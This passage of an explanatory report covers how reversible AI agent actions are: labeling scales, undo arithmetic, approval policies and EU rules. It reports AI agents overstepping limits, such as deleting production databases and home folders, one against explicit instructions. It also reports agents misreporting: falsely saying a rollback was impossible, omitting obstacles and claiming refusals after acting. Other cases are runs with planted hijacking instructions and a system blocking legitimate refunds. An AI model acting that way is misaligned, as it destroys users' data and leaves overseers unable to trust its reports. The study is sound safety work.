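| R3, hard to recover | 33 | 20 | 11 | 2 |
| R4, irreversible | 34 | 0 | 30 | 4 |
| Total | 148 | 67 | 75 | 6 |

Sufi kept only one of the 31 restorable labels, moving 15 of the other tools to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. These changes matter most in practice because the software released with the scale doesn't require approval for R1 actions by default.

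The totals overstate the problem for the whole catalogue because the review included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools, which make up most of the catalogue. If labels for the remaining tools changed at the same rates as those for reviewed tools of the same class, about 23 percent of all labels would go up and 3 percent would go down, compared with 45 and 4 percent in the review. Upward changes would still far outnumber downward ones.

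The bigger weakness is that the review wasn't independent. Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. Waghmare and Sufi say that the results measure neither accuracy nor agreement between independent reviewers. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change, who can reverse it, and whether to count possible failures. A reviewer who treats every automatic notification as a disclosure will raise many labels without learning anything new about the tools. The AI also made mistakes. For example, it suggested R0 for a browser search tool but overlooked an option to save the output to a file.

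So the review shows that the restorable labels didn't hold up under one stricter reading, but it can't show that the stricter reading was right. The undo experiments are better evidence on individual labels, and they found errors in both directions. The R1 label for committing in Git was too generous for pending merges, while the R4 label for updating rows in SQLite was too strict when the researchers had saved the old value and nobody had changed the row since. (The hints that tools carry about their own safety also differed from the draft labels, and were more often stricter than laxer.)

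### Judging the command instead of its effects

The same command can be harmless or destructive depending on what it acts on. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, gives the example of a command to run a file called script.py. Nobody can tell whether the command is safe without reading the file, so Cursor lets the small AI model that reviews such commands open files before it decides.

Everyday requests can be just as unclear. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, "clean the folder" and "reset the branch" can both lead to operations that destroy data. The Decoder reported that a later model, GPT-5.6, deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases when it had full access to their computers. The model tried to overwrite a setting that stores a folder's location and accidentally deleted the user's entire home folder.

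People also expect that if they can undo an action done one way, they can undo it when it is done another way. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes the investor Matt Shumer's report of losing almost all the files on a Mac. A person can usually recover a file dragged to the Trash, but the agent had used a command that bypasses the Trash.

In the lender's case, an assessor who looks only at the command correctly judges whether the flag change can be undone, but never considers the other eight points in the effect graph.

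### Multiplying good odds

An agent may make dozens of changes in one job, and the chance of restoring all of them falls as the number grows. If each change has a 99 percent chance of being restored, each looks safe when judged alone. But if the restorations succeed or fail independently, the chance of restoring all the changes in a 50-change job is 0.99^50, or about 61 percent.

| Changes in the job | Each restorable with 99 percent probability | Each restorable with 99.9 percent probability |
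|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 percent | 99 percent |
| 50 | 61 percent | 95 percent |
| 100 | 37 percent | 90 percent |
| 500 | Under 1 percent | 61 percent |

An operator who wants a 99 percent chance of restoring all 50 changes needs about a 99.98 percent chance of restoring each one. Scoring a sequence by its weakest step, as POLAR does, can hide how the risk of failure grows with the number of steps. If the scores were probabilities, 50 steps at 0.99 would score 0.99, although the chance that all 50 work is 0.61.

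This arithmetic is correct only if the restorations succeed or fail independently. If all 50 rely on the same backup, and a faulty backup is the only danger, they succeed or fail together. The chance of restoring everything is then 99 percent, but in the remaining 1 percent of cases the operator cannot undo any of the 50 changes.

### Noticing the mistake too late

Suppose a lender can reverse a certain kind of mistake for 30 days, and the undo works 99 percent of the time within that period. If staff notice 85 of every 100 mistakes in time, they undo about 84, so the real success rate across all mistakes is about 84 percent.

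The lender's own records may still show 99 percent. Staff try to undo only the mistakes they notice, so the other 15 never appear as failed attempts. An operator who estimates reversibility from past undos therefore leaves out the mistakes that have lasted longest. To correct for this, someone has to check a random sample of old actions, including those nobody complained about.

Some actions go unnoticed for a long time, such as the false police tip that Anthropic discovered after 72 days. Agents can also do a lot before anyone checks. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median stretch of work lasts about 45 seconds. But the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of stretches rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat. At one action every 10 seconds, an agent would take 270 actions in 45 minutes.

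Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent, which suggests that many of them were watching it. However, an interruption only prevents actions that haven't happened yet, so users still depend on undo to reverse the ones that have.

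### Relying on someone else's permission

Permission to make a change doesn't always come with permission to reverse it. A lender's program might be able to charge a $40 fee on its own but need a manager's signature to refund it. If managers sign 90 percent of refund requests in time, and the payment system processes 98 percent of those correctly, the borrower gets the money back in about 88 percent of cases. Someone who tests only the payment system will report 98 percent. If an outside organisation has to give permission, the chance of getting it is harder to estimate because that organisation has its own rules and priorities.

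### Backups that share the fate of the original

A second backup adds less protection if the same failure can make both unusable. If each backup has a 1 percent chance of being unusable and they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If they always fail together, the chance is 1 in 100, the same as with one backup. Even if only a tenth of the failures affect both, the chance is about 1 in 1,000, ten times the figure for independent backups.

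In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the storage volume that held the database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, stored the volume's backups with it, so the same deletion removed them. PocketOS's founder said at first that the newest usable copy was three months old. Railway later recovered data that PocketOS couldn't restore by itself.

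Before this deletion, the data looked recoverable because backups existed, but they offered no protection against deleting the volume. Afterwards, the loss looked more permanent than it was. The recovery still doesn't make the deletion strictly restorable, because PocketOS depended on Railway's staff. A full restoration would also have to include every booking up to the moment of deletion and any that customers would have made while the service was down.

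An agent's claim that data can't be recovered needs checking as much as a claim that it can, because people who believe it may give up too early. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database, despite instructions not to change anything. The agent told him a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

Neither incident helps establish how often people overestimate reversibility, because lost databases attract attention, while successful restores and undos that left an unnoticed fee in place rarely make the news.

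### How AI models handle destructive actions

An AI model that takes reversibility into account should be more careful before actions that are hard to undo. OpenAI began testing part of this after it noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found a user's edits. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them in place. OpenAI also created an evaluation of whether a model preserves such edits.

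OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports scores from this kind of evaluation, in which testers deliberately put a user's changes and data in the model's way. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

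The newer models scored lower on avoidance, but the comparison may not be entirely fair. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be cautious and trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. The second column is more informative than the first, because a model that did nothing would never overwrite anything. None of the four models both protected the user's work and completed the task correctly even half the time.

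OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a different test, in which models worked in realistic office software with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files. Every task could be completed safely. The researchers ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user.

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
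|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9 percent | 0.0 percent | 0.0 percent | 0.0 percent |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 percent | 6.8 percent | 7.4 percent | 4.3 percent |
| Improper release of data | 14.1 percent | 4.3 percent | 8.8 percent | 4.5 percent |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9 percent | 1.7 percent | 8.4 percent | 1.4 percent |

Astra is a clear improvement, and its score for destructive actions is nearly perfect. But released data and messages that someone has read can't be reliably taken back either, and Astra still made both kinds of mistake with the policy in place. An operator who looked only at the first row would conclude that the model no longer does anything irreversible. The test was deliberately difficult, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. OpenAI also cautions that a lack of failures in its tests doesn't prove a model is reliable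 in other settings.

Two newer models followed in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that they performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. An operator who relies on such a report may not learn that something went wrong until it is too late to undo the action.

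Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested more directly whether agents stop when they should. They built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should go ahead. The other differs in one detail, such as missing information or two conflicting records, so the agent should refuse or ask a question instead. An agent passes only if it gets both tasks right, so always acting and always refusing both score zero.

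The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 percent of the pairs. On average, the models were right on 80.6 percent of the tasks they should have done and 59.1 percent of those they should have declined. Some cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, leaving the traveller without a flight. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

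In a study by Liu and colleagues, about half the tasks asked the agent to change something, and the rest asked only for information. When the models should have stopped, they refused about equally often on both kinds of task, even though a wrong change is usually harder to put right than a wrong report. A judge classed 63 percent of their answers as refusals on tasks involving changes and 62 percent on the others. In 2.6 percent of the runs that called for stopping, the agent went ahead and then claimed to have refused. The newest models in the study were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and later ones may do better.

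These tests measure what models do, not what they believe about reversibility. A model that cancels a flight too soon may have misjudged how easy it is to get the seat back, not considered the question, or misunderstood what it was allowed to do. eWeek reported that OpenAI had found GPT-5.6 could assume it had permission for anything the user hadn't explicitly prohibited. More accurate reversibility labels would help with misjudgments, but they wouldn't stop a model that ignores them.

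### How far the evidence supports "routinely"

This evidence doesn't show how often people overestimate reversibility. Anthropic's researchers classified actions without trying to undo them, and Waghmare and Sufi chose their experiments to test particular claims. To measure the frequency, someone would have to draw actions at random, record a prediction of whether each could be undone before it ran, attempt the undo after a realistic delay, and check the result as in a round-trip test.

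A "restorable" label is probably too generous if it is based on a tool's name or documented undo and nobody has traced the effects. The 30 raised labels are only weak evidence of this because the review wasn't independent, but the Git experiment confirms it for one tool. The arithmetic also shows that estimates for a single, promptly noticed action are too high for a long job or a mistake that staff discover late.

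The evidence doesn't show that people always overestimate reversibility. After a visible loss, they may underestimate it and give up on data that someone could still recover. So an operator should doubt a "restorable" label before the action runs. After a loss, the operator should try every restore function and ask the hosting provider before giving up on the data.

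## Deciding which actions the system may take alone

An operator who knows what an undo would leave behind still has to give the software a rule for deciding, before each action, whether to go ahead, ask a person, or stop. The rule can use labels people have given to tools, a program's search for a way to undo the planned action, or a single figure for a whole task.

### Labeling tools in advance

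Waghmare and Sufi take the labeling approach with their R0 to R4 scale. All 536 tools in their catalogue use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to other software. Each tool's main label describes the broadest thing it can do, and extra rules lower the label for particular uses known to be safe. The absence of an obviously dangerous word isn't enough to show that a use is safe. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can also call a function that changes data.

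Labeling is slow, and MCP already lets a tool's maker attach hints about whether the tool only reads, whether it destroys anything, and whether it deals with outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi tested whether these hints could replace the labels. They used the hints to assign R0 to read-only tools and R4 to tools that deal with outside systems. The remaining tools got R3 if they were destructive and R1 if not. The hints and labels differed for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. The table shows how much these differences affect permissions.

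| | Hint lets the tool run (R0 or R1) | Hint requires approval (R3 or R4) |
|---|---|---|
| Label lets the tool run (R0 or R1) | 290 | 41 |
| Label requires approval (R2 to R4) | 20 | 130 |

For 57 of the 118 tools, the difference wouldn't change whether a person has to approve the action. The 20 tools in the bottom left matter most because an operator who relied on hints would let them run unsupervised. Ten of these 20 had a read-only hint and an R4 label.

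The hints can't express R2, because MCP has no field for compensation. They also leave out who may perform the undo, what it costs and how long it remains possible. The protocol includes a warning against trusting hints from an untrusted source. But the labels are drafts that haven't been verified either, so neither set can be used as the standard for judging the other. An operator could check by hand the tools on which the two sets disagree, starting with those 20.

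### Searching for an undo before acting

POLAR, a system by Kang and colleagues that scores undo steps, is based on a hand-written list that uses five relations. The person who writes the list gives each entry a confidence, w, between 0 and 1.

| Relation | Meaning | Score for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Another tool exactly reverses this one | w |
| Bounded reversibility | The undo works only while some condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
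| Compensation | Another tool offsets this one, with a named loss | w × (1 - loss) |
| Irreversible consumption | The tool uses something up for good | 0 |
| External side effect | The tool affects something outside the system | 0 |

Before an agent changes anything, POLAR checks the current state and works backwards through the planned calls, looking for an undo for each. The score of the whole plan is that of its weakest step:

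score = min over undo steps u of s(u)

Suppose the lender's list gives 0.99 for clearing the late flag and 0.95 for restoring the card limit while the old limit is on file. Refunding the fee has a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, so it gets 0.95 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855. The plan scores 0.855, the lowest of the three, and passes the threshold of 0.80. If the plan also includes the warning letter, which is an external side effect, the score drops to 0 and POLAR blocks it. But the letter counts only if whoever wrote the list knew that the flag triggers it. The version that Kang and colleagues tested did not simulate the full state after an action, so it couldn't have detected the letter by itself.

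In tests on simulated customer service work with six AI models in three domains, POLAR raised the average reward in only 8 of the 18 pairs of model and domain. The reward measured whether the agent completed its task correctly, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Domain | Models that improved | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | 0.182 | 0.119 |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | 0.029 | 0.242 |
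| Telecom | 3 of 6 | 0.053 | 0.060 |

On airline tasks, the two models that did best without POLAR did worse with it. In retail, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations because of their outside effects. Customers often have good reason to ask for these, so an agent that can't process them is of little use to a retailer. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the user to confirm instead of refusing, but their surviving records are too incomplete to compare the two versions.

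A further test raises doubts about the gains. The airline list contains no exact inverses, so POLAR refused almost every change when the researchers set it to accept only exact inverses. This raised one model's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the test doesn't show that searching for an undo worked better than refusing nearly everything. The reward also doesn't measure prevented harm, and POLAR might look better or worse on a test that did.

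How many decisions pass also depends on the threshold. In one set of logged airline decisions where the search had found some undo, 36.6 percent passed at 0.80 but only 17.6 percent at 0.85. An operator who adopts the method would have to choose a threshold for each domain, with little evidence about which is safe. POLAR does offer a proposed undo and its weakest step, and a person can check both before the agent acts.

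### One figure for a whole task

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, rate the set of tools an agent has for a task. Their four classes of action correspond roughly to R0, R1, R2 and R4. Their *reversibility ratio* is

ratio = (tools that change nothing or are exactly reversible) / (all tools available for the task)

An agent with 20 tools, one that posts letters and 19 that are harmless or reversible, has a ratio of 0.95. According to the paper, the expected number of actions that are neither harmless nor reversible is at least (1 - ratio) times the total number of actions, or 5 in every 100 here. That holds only under some assumption about how often the agent uses each tool, such as equal use. The number would be 50 in every 100 if the agent posted letters half the time, and zero, which is below the supposed minimum, if it never posted one.

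The ratio also depends on how actions are labeled. Zhai and colleagues give setting and unsetting a flag as an example of an exactly reversible action, and by that standard the late mark would raise the lender's ratio. The figure could help a designer compare two sets of tools for the same job, but it isn't enough to decide whether a particular action should run without approval.

Their main argument doesn't depend on the ratio. Once an agent has sent an email or settled a payment, a better planner or a more capable model can't remove the difficulty of reversing that action. The operator has to change the tools or the order of the work.

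They also tested a way to limit how much an agent undoes when a user changes the instructions halfway through a task. Their program finds the earliest conflicting action that it can't exactly reverse, and undoes the work from that point on. In tests with simulated tools, it discarded an average of 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 when the agent started again from the beginning. An AI judge scored the results about equally, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5. The method saved completed work but not computing, since the model processed about 17 percent more text than when it started again.

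### What it costs to ask

People who are asked for approval too often may start approving without looking. To see how often different rules would require approval, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents based on an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of these, 1,209 were ordinary and 949 contained planted instructions meant to hijack the agent.

The paper's own rule requires approval for R2, R3 and R4 actions. Once the agent has read any data, the rule also requires approval before the agent sends something out, unless the destination is on an approved list. The paper compares this rule with a plain read/write rule, which requires approval for every change, and with a rule that requires approval only for severe actions.

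| Rule | Approvals in the ordinary runs | Harmful actions it would have stopped to ask about |
|---|---|---|
| Severe actions only | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Every change | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| R0 to R4 classes, with the check on sending | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

The classes required nine more approvals than the read/write rule, and both required about 1.6 per run. If each approval takes 30 seconds, the total would be almost 16 hours under either rule. Of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without interrupting anyone under the classes, compared with 118 under the read/write rule.

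The extra protection is less certain than the last column suggests. The rule catches the 11 additional harmful actions only if it treats visiting a web page as a possible way to leak data. If it treats such visits as ordinary reading, it catches 18 of 29, the same as the read/write rule. The 29 cases also leave out some of the 47 successful attacks, because the researchers couldn't match the others to a particular action. The recordings also can't show whether a person would have spotted the attack or simply clicked "approve".

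### Reversible actions that do great harm

A reversibility class doesn't measure severity, so it can't by itself determine which actions the system may take alone. Suppose a benefits agency wrongly stops someone's payments for two months and then pays the arrears in full. The agency may class this as compensable, but the person may have lost their home before the money arrived. An irreversible action can also do little harm, as the table shows.

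| | Little harm before the undo | Great harm before the undo |
|---|---|---|
| Compensable | A $40 fee that the lender refunds the next day | Two months without benefits, followed by arrears |
| Irreversible | A false tip that a spam filter catches | Deleting the only copy of a patient's records |

Besides testing the undo, an operator needs to estimate the worst that could plausibly happen before it takes effect. If that would be serious, a person should approve the action even if the undo has passed every test.

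Small harms can also add up, but a pre-approved budget for R2 actions can limit the total. If the lender normally charges about 40 late fees each working day, it could let the fee program charge up to 50 a day and require approval for any more. In nine days, a faulty program could then charge at most 450 borrowers a total of $18,000, whereas without the cap it could charge every borrower the lender has.

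### Making more of an action reversible

An operator can often change an action so that less of it needs approval, most simply by saving the prior state first. Waghmare and Sufi let an operator treat some actions as R1 on this basis if it declares what the system will save, how to restore it and how long to keep the copy. The system has to confirm the copy before it acts. If it can't, the action keeps its original class. A saved file can't justify a lower class for a payment or a message, because the copy doesn't help reverse either.

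Saving state barely reduced the number of approvals in the replay. The agents added text to files 59 times, but only 15 of these additions met the conditions, and 14 of those were in runs with planted instructions. Approvals in ordinary runs fell from 1,904 to 1,903. Agents that mostly edit private files would presumably benefit more.

Pairing each step with a compensation helps with actions that outsiders can see. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga method to groups of AI agents. Its system records what each step did, what its compensation requires and which later steps depend on it. If a flight booking fails, the system uses those dependencies to work out which hotel and train bookings to cancel, and in what order.

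SagaLLM has the usual limits of a saga. A hotel may turn away another guest because of a booking that the system later cancels, and a mistake in which no step fails, like the late mark, doesn't trigger compensation. Chang and Geng say that a failed workflow returns to the original state, but this isn't strictly true if the hotel keeps a deposit.

STRATUS, a system by Chen, Pan and colleagues, uses AI agents to repair faults in cloud services, making changes in small groups. As Kang and colleagues describe it, the system saves a checkpoint for each group, and an undo agent lists the actions taken so that it can reverse them. The system uses a single measure of the fault's severity to decide whether to keep each group of changes. This check should catch a repair that makes the measured fault worse, but not one that damages something the measure leaves out. According to the survey *Advancements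 in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), the evidence for practices like this comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

Releasing changes in small batches limits how many people a mistake can reach. Suppose the lender updates its payment-matching program, and 5 percent of the new late flags are wrong. The chance that the first 100 flags include at least one mistake is

1 - 0.95^100 = 0.994, or 99.4 percent

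Staff who check all 100 carefully will almost certainly find the fault before it spreads. If only 1 percent of the flags are wrong, the chance of finding the fault falls to 63 percent, and the lender needs a batch of about 300 to raise it to 95 percent. The lender has to finish checking each batch before releasing the next, or it will do the same damage more slowly.

Delay works similarly. Gray, Microsoft, and Zhai and colleagues all recommend leaving irreversible steps until late in the work. The operator can also hold back an action's effects for a fixed period, but this delay has a drawback.

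### Whether the lender should hold its flags

Suppose the lender sets 10,000 late flags a year and 100 of them are wrong. Correcting a mistake costs $5 before the bureau file goes out and $400 afterwards, when staff have to deal with the bureaus, the borrower and perhaps a regulator. At present, staff catch 30 of the 100 mistakes early. The annual cost is

30 × $5 + 70 × $400 = $28,150

The lender considers hiding each new flag from its other programs for five days, while staff check it against payments that haven't been matched to a loan. They would then catch 80 mistakes early, and the cost would fall to

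80 × $5 + 20 × $400 = $8,400

The hold saves $19,750 a year, but it delays all 10,000 flags, including the 9,900 correct ones. It therefore pays if the delay costs less than about $1.98 per flag. The same result comes from multiplying the error rate by the rise in early catches and by the difference in correction costs:

0.01 × 0.5 × $395 = $1.975

This formula lets an operator see which assumptions matter. If only 50 of the flags were wrong, the hold would be worth half as much, about $0.99 per flag. If nobody checked the flags during the five days, the share of errors caught early might stay at 30 percent, and the hold would be worth nothing.

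A hold can make mistakes harder to find. A warning letter may prompt borrowers to call and say they have paid, but they don't get the letter during a hold. Staff therefore need another way to find mistakes, such as looking for unmatched payments.

The lender could instead have a person approve every flag. If each approval takes two minutes and staff cost $30 an hour, approvals cost $1 each, or $10,000 a year.

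| Policy | Mistakes caught early | Correction cost | Cost of approvals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra check | 30 | $28,150 | $0 | $28,150 |
| Five-day hold | 80 | $8,400 | $0 | $8,400, plus the cost of delay |
| Careful approval | 90 | $4,450 | $10,000 | $14,450 |
| Hurried approval | 50 | $20,250 | $10,000 | $30,250 |

Careful approval catches the most mistakes, but the hold is cheaper if the delay costs less than about $0.61 per flag. Hurried approval costs more than having no extra check, and staff could easily get into the habit of it because 99 of every 100 flags are correct.

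These figures include only the lender's costs. If each late correction also costs the borrower $1,000, perhaps through a more expensive loan, the hold is worth using as long as it costs no more than about $6.98 per flag. A lender that leaves out the borrower's losses may reject a hold that would save more than it costs overall.

### Permissions for the late mark

If the flag automatically triggers a letter, the lender should put the flag in the same class as the letter. The lender can classify them separately by splitting them into two steps, each with its own permission.

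| Step | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Set the flag | The program may act alone | No other program can read the flag for five days |
| Charge $40 | The program may act alone after the hold, up to 50 times a day | Staff have already approved refunds for mistakes |
| Cut the card limit | A person approves each cut | The lender can restore the limit but not a refused purchase |
| Post the letters and send the bureau file | A person approves each batch after checking a sample | The lender can't recall either |

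The program can still set every flag without approval, because only the consequences that are hardest to reverse now require it. This also protects the borrower better than requiring approval for the flag itself, since the approver might not know what the other programs will do with the flag.

These permissions should expire. Ding and colleagues warn that a stored credential can keep giving an agent access long after the user meant it to end. A reversibility label can also become wrong when somebody changes a tool or connects a new program to it. The lender should therefore review the table whenever a new program gets access to the flag, and at least once a year in case nobody reports such a change.

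### Showing what an undo will leave behind

A person deciding whether to undo something also needs to know what the undo won't reverse. TaskVM, the system in *Task-State Governance*, shows a preview before a rollback, listing the steps it would restore and marking effects it can't automatically compensate for. Items that nobody can restore stay locked and are labeled with the reason.

In automated tests, TaskVM restored the earlier state in 4 of the 6 trials that called for it. Two simpler agents had no restore function and failed in all eight of their trials. In a separate study, 37 people used both TaskVM and a chat interface, with the same agent results in each. They reported more trust in TaskVM and more control over recovery. The study doesn't show that they made better decisions, and greater trust could do harm if the preview is incomplete.

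A preview could be incomplete because TaskVM bases its rollback plan on its own record of completed actions. If TaskVM had set the late flag, its record wouldn't include the fee that another program charged. A preview for the lender would have to use the effect graph instead. The preview could show the following before a clerk confirms the reset.

| Effect | What the clerk would see |
|---|---|
| Flag, fee and card limit | The reset will restore the flag and the limit, and refund $40 |
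| Bureau file | The lender will send a correction, which may take a month to appear |
| Letter and refused purchases | The reset will not change these |
| Banks that bought a credit report | Unknown |

The last row matters because a clerk who sees no mention of the banks may assume that the mistake never reached them.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, meaning those it lists as posing particular dangers to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under *Article 14* of the Act, the people overseeing a system must be able to decide not to use it in a particular case, to "disregard, override or reverse the output", and to stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated results, as in the hurried approvals above.

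The article doesn't specify what reversing an output has to achieve. If the output is the late flag, a reset button arguably satisfies the wording, even though the fee and the letter remain. But the article also says oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which supports a broader reading. To be safe under either reading, an operator should plan to correct the consequences too.

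These duties don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists a start date of December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Under the amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If a public authority uses the system, its provider and the authority must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

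Even then, the Act may not cover the lender. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classes AI that scores people's creditworthiness for consumer loans as high-risk, but not AI that monitors existing loans solely for the lender's internal risk management. The program that cuts card limits is harder to classify, because it monitors existing borrowers but also changes how much they can spend. A simple program that matches payments to loans may not count as AI under the Act.

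The Commission treats AI that flags benefit applications for a fraud investigation as high-risk even when a person then takes over the case, because the flag alone can lead to a delay or a suspended payment.
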